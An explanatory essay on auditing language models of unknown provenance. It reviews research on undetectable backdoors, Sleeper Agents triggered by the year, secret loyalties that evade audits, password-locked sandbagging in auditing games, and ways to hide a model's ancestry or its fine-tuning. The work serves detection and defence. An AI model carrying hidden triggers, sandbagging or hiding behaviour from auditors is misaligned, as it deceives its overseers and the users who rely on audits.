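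These figures are only illustrative. Every model in the collection has a hidden behaviour, so the study does not measure false alarms. Sheshadri and colleagues also say that behaviours implanted by narrow fine-tuning may be easier to find than ones that arise in ordinary training, and that nobody knows which of their methods best resembles the training of future models.

One of their tools recovered part of the training history from the model itself by having it write the user's side of a conversation. Some models praised the work of Anthropic researchers but treated everyone else normally, which ordinary conversation rarely exposed. With the tool, such a model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, because its training conversations had included such users. The auditor followed this up and identified the behaviour in 14 of 16 attempts.

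### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

The engineer's message about the office door was so useful only because he had hidden the badge number well. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved how well someone could hide such a secret in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. They imagine a bank that pays another company to train a network to approve loans. The company plants a backdoor that lets anyone who knows the secret get an application approved by changing it slightly.

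One of their theorems covers an auditor who can only submit inputs and read outputs. If secure digital signatures exist, as nearly all cryptographers believe, someone can add a backdoor to any network in such a way that no efficient auditor can find even one input on which the altered network differs from the original. (An efficient auditor is one whose computing time grows only moderately with the size of the problem.)

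Another theorem, by Goldwasser and colleagues, covers certain simple networks built on random features. Even an auditor who has the architecture, all the weights and the training data cannot do noticeably better than guessing whether such a network has a backdoor. The proofs assume that one of two well-studied problems, continuous learning with errors or sparse principal component analysis, is too hard for any efficient method. To plant the backdoor, the company tampers only with the random numbers that the training procedure uses, and otherwise trains the network on the data exactly as it should.

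Consider what this does to the auditor's probabilities. Whatever test she runs,

odds of a backdoor afterwards = odds before × P(result | backdoor) / P(result | no backdoor)

No efficient test can make the fraction differ much from 1, except through results that almost never occur, because a test that did so would detect the backdoor, which the theorem shows is impossible. She therefore finishes with about the same odds she started with, and those depend on what she knows about the company. She might have started at one in a thousand because the bank's own staff had trained the network, or at one in ten because the contractor has been convicted of fraud, and a year of testing would leave either figure about the same.

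This is the limiting case for historical evidence. An auditor without computational limits would need only the weights, but a real auditor learns almost nothing about this question from them. The training data doesn't help either, since the theorem holds even if she has it. Nearly all her useful evidence is about who chose the random numbers and what they wanted. If the bank had chosen the numbers itself and could check that the company used them, the company could not have planted a backdoor in this way.

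The theorems rule out a general argument that enough inspection must eventually make training history irrelevant. They don't show that language models are full of undetectable backdoors. The stronger theorem is about networks far simpler than a language model. The theorem about signatures covers any network, but it doesn't guarantee that the backdoor stays hidden from someone who can inspect the weights, and a signature checker attached to a language model might well look odd.

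### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Vaikuntanathan, Jonathan Shafer and Neekon Vafa showed in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) that someone can sometimes get rid of a backdoor without being able to detect it. In the simplest version, a network is supposed to multiply its input by three, but somebody has planted a wrong answer for 2,731. A user who wants the answer for that number picks another at random, say 5,118, and runs the network on 5,118 and on the sum of the two, 7,849. The network returns 15,354 and 23,547. The difference is 8,193, which is the correct answer for 2,731, and the network never received 2,731 as an input.

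The published methods are more elaborate because they allow for a network that makes some unintended mistakes. They don't require the user to have access to the weights or to suspect anyone, but the true answers must follow a suitable pattern, such as being close to a linear or polynomial function of the input. If they do, the user can trust the corrected answers without knowing who trained the network. Nobody has found a comparable pattern in good replies to refund requests, so a company with a language model on its help desk can't use these methods.

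Ordinary further training is a less reliable remedy. The 2022 paper also proves that someone can build a backdoor that survives it. *Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024, reports a practical example. Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and training on adversarial prompts did not reliably remove the behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to notice.

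### Finding backdoors in practice

A few months later, Anthropic researchers reported that a simple classifier could predict from the internal activity of these backdoored models whether they were about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 0.99. The classifier can detect the danger once someone uses the trigger, but it doesn't identify the trigger for an auditor. The researchers also warned that the signal might be so clear only because of how the backdoors had been made.

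Other methods look for the trigger. Backdoored language models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor, and in 2026 Blake Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft described a scanner that relies on this. It prompts a model to reproduce those examples, then searches them for likely triggers. Like the tool that had models write the user's lines, the scanner recovers training data from the weights.

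Without the training data or something recovered from it, auditors have usually needed a hint. In *Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior*, one team trained two similar networks, only one with hidden harmful behaviour, and another team had to identify which one. With hints, one family of methods identified the harmful image network every time. For language models, every effective method needed a hint about the kind of input that would trigger the behaviour.

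*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) shows that auditors can miss a secret loyalty even with a good hint. The models secretly served a particular party under certain conditions. Five standard questioning techniques never detected the loyalty, even when the auditors knew the condition that activated it. Detection rose only when the auditors knew whom the models served, and the rise was modest. In a real case, information about who paid for a model's training might identify that party.

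With access to the training data, auditors in Egler and colleagues' best result at a low false-alarm rate caught 56.2 per cent of harmful models and flagged 1 per cent of harmless ones. That result covers all eight attacks, only one of which they class as a backdoor, and a 1 per cent rate amounts to a single false alarm in 100 audits. If these rates held in general, the share of alarms that were correct would depend heavily on how many customers were malicious. It would be about 5 per cent if one customer in a thousand were malicious, and about 86 per cent if one in ten were.

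## Auditing a model of unknown provenance

A model's provenance covers its developer, its base model, its data and any later changes. Someone who downloads a model from a stranger may not know whether the stranger trained it, altered it or only renamed it, and she has only the stranger's word for any description that came with it. She also has no record of how often such strangers are malicious, whereas a company that fine-tunes models for its customers can count how many of them have turned out to be.

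### No history, no record and a false record

An auditor may well receive a file of weights from an anonymous account. The model has an ordinary training history, but nobody has told her what it is. Or she may receive a file with a detailed description that is false, perhaps because somebody changed the weights after the developer wrote it. She will never encounter Swampman or the untrained duplicate, which have no history and are known to have none.

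An unlabelled model was still trained somehow, and that training shaped its weights whether or not the auditor ever learns what it was. Similarly, when a hospital admits an unconscious man without papers, the doctors assume that he has some medical history and choose drugs with the common allergies in mind.

### What the Swampman story gets right and wrong

The intuition that a creature without a past would be unpredictable is partly right. Millikan's argument about swamp people implies that auditors can't use what they have learned from trained models to make predictions about a network made by coin tosses, unless they know that it matches a trained one.

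If an auditor knows only that an anonymous model writes fluent English, she can use what is known about language models in general, but not what is known about the models of one careful developer.

A model without a training history can pose a risk even if it has no goals. If a trained policy orders drugs for a pharmacy and doubles every tenth order of morphine, its untrained duplicate will do the same. Butlin would deny that the duplicate has goals, and nobody planted a fault in it, but the pharmacy will still end up with too much morphine.

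It would also be wrong to conclude that nobody could predict anything about such a model, because direct tests still work. Suppose an auditor picks 10,000 requests at random from those that customers send, and the model handles all of them properly. If it mishandled 3 in every 10,000 such requests, the chance of a clean run would be

(1 − 0.0003)^10,000 ≈ 0.05

She can therefore be fairly confident that the true rate is lower than that. The calculation doesn't depend on where the weights came from, so it works as well for a network with random weights as for a trained one. It does assume that future requests will resemble the ones she tested, and that nobody will choose a request to cause trouble. She can't take the second assumption for granted when she doesn't know who made the model.

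### Somebody chose to send it

An auditor who doesn't know a model's history should spread her probability over the histories it might have had. If each h is a possible history and B is the behaviour that worries her, her forecast is

P(B) = Σ P(B | h) × P(h | the model reached her in this way)

The last term includes the condition because models don't reach auditors at random. Suppose that one published model in a thousand has a hidden trigger, and that people who have planted one are 50 times as likely as other people to offer their model anonymously to a bank. Among models offered this way, the odds of a trigger are 50 to 999, or just under 5 per cent. An auditor who started from the rate among published models would greatly underestimate the risk. Swampman doesn't raise this problem, because lightning created him by accident and without any motive.

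Thinking about possible histories also helps her decide what to test. If the model is probably a well-known release under a new name, she can look for that release. If someone may have sent it with bad intentions, she can ask what that person would want from a bank and start by testing how the model handles loans and transfers.

### Ten thousand clean tests and one matching hash

Suppose the auditor rounds her figure up and puts the probability of a hidden trigger in the anonymous model at 5 per cent. For a documented release from a developer she knows, she would say 0.1 per cent. She now runs 10,000 tests on the anonymous model, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of hitting the trigger if there is one, and all of them come back clean. A model with a trigger would pass all these tests 99.999 per cent of the time, so the new probability is

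0.05 × 0.99999 / (0.05 × 0.99999 + 0.95) = 0.0499995

She learned a lot about ordinary requests from the same number of tests, but they hardly changed her estimate of the probability that the model has a trigger. She would need about four billion clean tests to lower that estimate from 5 per cent to 0.1 per cent.

Next she calculates the file's hash, a short string of characters computed from all the bits in the file. It matches the hash that the developer published for the documented release. With a modern hash function, two different files practically never have the same hash, and nobody knows how to construct two that do. The anonymous file therefore contains the same weights as the release, and she can lower her probability to 0.1 per cent.

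As with the untrained duplicate, it makes no difference how this copy arose. An auditor who knows that the release and the copy have the same weights can't reasonably make different forecasts for them, though someone persuaded by Davidson's verdict might want to trust the release more because only it has a reputable training history.

If she finds a reason to distrust the copy, it applies to the release as well. For instance, she might suspect that the sender picked this release because he knows of a trigger that its developer missed. That would be a reason to raise her estimate above 0.1 per cent for both files.

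The figure of 0.1 per cent also assumes that the developer's record is true. The hash connects the copy to the release, but it can't show that the developer described the release honestly. Suppose the auditor thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that the record is false, in which case she would trust the release no more than an anonymous upload. Her probability is then

0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.00198

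or about 0.2 per cent, so a small doubt about the record has doubled it.

### Five models and no histories

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, December 2025), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic gave a team of auditors five models of unknown provenance and asked which were sandbagging, or concealing what they could do. Developers test models for dangerous abilities, so a model that sandbags on those tests may look safer than it is.

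Another team had prepared the models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, underperformed unless the prompt contained a password. Cedar imitated a weaker model on many kinds of task. Oak underperformed only on hacking puzzles, and its "password" was a list of tools indented by two spaces instead of the usual four. The other three were harmless, but two of them had distracting habits, such as switching into Greek or using too many double negatives.

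The auditors had 160 working hours to question the models and study their internal activity. They classified only Oak correctly. Oak was sandbagging on the hacking puzzles, but they were more suspicious of its answers on a reasoning test, where it was not. They accused all three harmless models and recommended Cedar as the only one fit to deploy.

They then received another 80 hours and permission to fine-tune the models. After training on a single correct answer, Cedar improved so much that they recognised it as a sandbagger. They also correctly judged Maple harmless, but wrongly changed their minds about Oak. They finished with two right out of five, while tossing a coin for each model would have averaged 2.5.

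The auditors' mistake about Yew, a harmless model, is the most relevant to provenance. Yew was a copy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model the auditors already had as a trusted reference, with extra layers that passed their input on unchanged. These layers made Yew look larger without affecting its output. The auditors expected it to do better than the reference, became suspicious when it repeated commands that had already failed, and put the probability of sandbagging at 95 per cent. If they had known how Yew was made, they would have had to trust it exactly as much as the reference.

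Taylor and colleagues barred the auditors from working out which model each of the five was made from, because the auditors could then have compared the two models' scores. The comparison would have been especially useful for Cedar, which was made from a much stronger model than the one it imitated.

The game had no second team that knew the models' origins, so it didn't measure how much that knowledge would have helped. Taylor and colleagues suspect that the auditors exaggerated their probabilities, because the rules required at least 90 per cent for a sandbagger and at most 50 per cent for a harmless model. In an easier practice game with simpler models, the auditors identified one of two sandbaggers and had no false positives.

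A developer who only wants to measure a model's abilities could do so without knowing who trained it to hide them. Training on one correct demonstration of a task restored full performance on that task in both sandbaggers, although the auditors ran out of time to try it on Oak's hacking puzzles. But the same training sometimes improved harmless models too, which made it less reliable for identifying sandbaggers. It might also work less well on models that hide their abilities for reasons of their own.

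### Testing for ancestry

Outside an auditing game, auditors can try to trace a model's origins. A hash matching that of a published model would identify it, but changing even one weight changes the hash, and people often fine-tune, compress or merge published models before sharing them again. Since 2025, researchers have developed several tests that can detect when a model was derived from another in these ways.

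An auditor who has the weights of both models can check whether similar units appear in the same positions. The order of units within a layer is arbitrary, because two units can swap places and keep their connections without changing what the network computes. Two networks that started from separate random weights should therefore have no tendency to keep similar units in the same positions. Fine-tuning usually preserves the order, so a shared order is strong evidence of shared ancestry.

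*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture, which make 210 pairs, and identified all 69 related pairs. One of the models had received further training on 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as Llama 2 was trained on, and the tests still detected its ancestry.

Someone who wanted to hide a model's ancestry could shuffle its units after fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues therefore developed another test that first matches the two models' units. It reliably separated related from unrelated models in their experiments, even after they retrained whole layers, but it doesn't give the exact error probabilities that the original tests do. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) describes a faster method that shuffling doesn't affect. It made no errors on two collections of small networks, and correctly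 identified three related and seven unrelated models in a comparison with Llama 2. It works only on models with compatible architectures, and it can't show which of two related models came first.

An auditor who can only send prompts has to infer a model's ancestry from how closely its behaviour matches that of other models. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that gives two models the same random prompts, counts how often they choose the same next word, and checks whether they agree more than unrelated models do. On collections containing over 600 models, 90 to 95 per cent of the relationships it reported were real, and it found 80 to 90 per cent of those that existed. The test can miss a heavily modified descendant, and it can mistake similar training data for ancestry. The second error is a serious risk, because *Blackbox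 Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that separately trained models can behave more alike than a model and its real descendant.

Kuditipudi and colleagues avoid the problem by using the order of the training data. Language models tend to remember examples from late in training better than earlier ones. If a developer shuffled her data at random and recorded the order, she can check whether a suspect model gives higher probabilities to the examples she used later. An unrelated model should show no such pattern. For all but six of more than 40 fine-tuned models, the pattern was so strong that chance would produce it at most about once in 100 million attempts. However, the method needs a detailed training record for the suspected ancestor, which many developers don't publish.

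These tests can leave several candidates. The method in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) returns a set of models that, with at least a chosen level of confidence, includes every true ancestor. An auditor spreading her probability over possible histories can then concentrate on the candidates in the set.

### What a parent can and cannot vouch for

Suppose a test shows that the anonymous model at the bank descends from the documented release, but the hashes don't match. This is much less reassuring than a matching hash, because somebody has changed the weights. Training a large model from scratch costs millions of dollars, so someone planting a trigger will usually start from a well-known release, as an honest hobbyist would. If nine in ten malicious uploads and nine in ten honest ones have a parent like this, finding the parent leaves the probability of a trigger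 at 5 per cent. But the auditor can now compare the model with its parent.

A finding that two models are unrelated can also mislead the auditor. Both Zhu and colleagues and Thakur and Khoury count a model as unrelated to its teacher if it started from fresh random weights and learned by imitating the teacher's outputs. Such a student may still have learned the teacher's faults. Because the test checks only for inherited weights, an auditor worried about a fault in the teacher can't use it to rule out the same fault in the student.

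Ancestry tests also help auditors check a model's record. Nikolić and colleagues describe a startup that fine-tunes another company's model and claims to have trained its own from scratch, to avoid the licence terms. An auditor who discovers the parent knows that part of the record is false, and should trust the rest less. How much more she should worry about a hidden trigger depends on why the startup lied. If it wanted to avoid licence fees, it had reason to hide the parent whether or not the model contained anything dangerous.

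### Traces that fine-tuning leaves

Once the auditor has found the parent model, she can look for signs of how somebody fine-tuned it. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, gave 10,000 ordinary web texts to a model before and after fine-tuning, and averaged the difference in its internal activity over the first few tokens. The texts had nothing to do with the fine-tuning, but when the researchers amplified this average difference while the fine-tuned model was writing, the model produced text that resembled its fine-tuning data.

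One of their examples was a student model that had learned to love cats from a teacher's number sequences. When they amplified the difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the response mentioned "a cozy cat coffee". In this case, the weights revealed a preference that a reader of the training data would have missed.

Minder and colleagues then tested whether the method could help an automated auditor. They used 33 models that researchers had fine-tuned for experiments, for example to believe false facts about baking or to give risky financial advice. With the traces and five chances to question each model, the auditor identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91 per cent of them. The best auditor without the traces did so for 39 per cent, even with 50 chances. Both did worse on the details, where the auditor with the traces scored at least 4 out of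 5 for 30 per cent of the models, compared with 1 per cent for the one without them.

The method needs a version of the model from before the fine-tuning, though not necessarily the immediate parent. Comparing the model with an earlier ancestor, from before its training as a chatbot, worked about as well. A worse limitation is that the traces seem to come from training on a narrow subject. Ordinary chatbot training left little or no trace. When Minder and colleagues mixed the fine-tuning data with an equal amount of unrelated web text, their auditor could no longer reliably identify even the subject. Anyone who wanted to hide what they had taught a model could do the same, although in some models the mixing also weakened what the fine-tuning was supposed to teach. A strong trace is therefore good evidence about a model's history, but a model without one may still have been fine-tuned.

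The backdoor scanner in Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) needs no earlier version of the model, but it relies on the model repeating its backdoor examples. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) checked this assumption on a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Of 512 short passages that the model wrote without a prompt, only one had any connection with the backdoor, and that passage, a question about the title of the fourth book, would not have activated it. This suggests that a trigger consisting of a subject and a tone may be harder to recover than a fixed string, although the check did not test the whole scanner.

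### Composer 2 and its base model

A record can also be incomplete without concealing anything dangerous. In March 2026, the software company Cursor launched Composer 2, a coding model that scored 61.3 on the company's own benchmark, compared with 58.2 for Claude Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026). Users noticed references to Kimi, a family of models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and pressed Cursor for an explanation. Cursor then confirmed it had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026).

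In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor had used its model as part of an authorised commercial partnership. Cursor later described its training method in a paper, and *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* names Kimi's published weights as the starting point for the next version, Composer 2.5.

Before it was confirmed that Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5, an outside auditor would have had to consider several possible base models, and the possibility that Cursor had trained the model from scratch. Afterwards, she could test Composer 2 for known faults in Kimi K2.5. She couldn't assume it had inherited them, because Cursor said that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model had gone into the base. Cursor's own training, which used the rest, could have removed some of Kimi's faults and added others.
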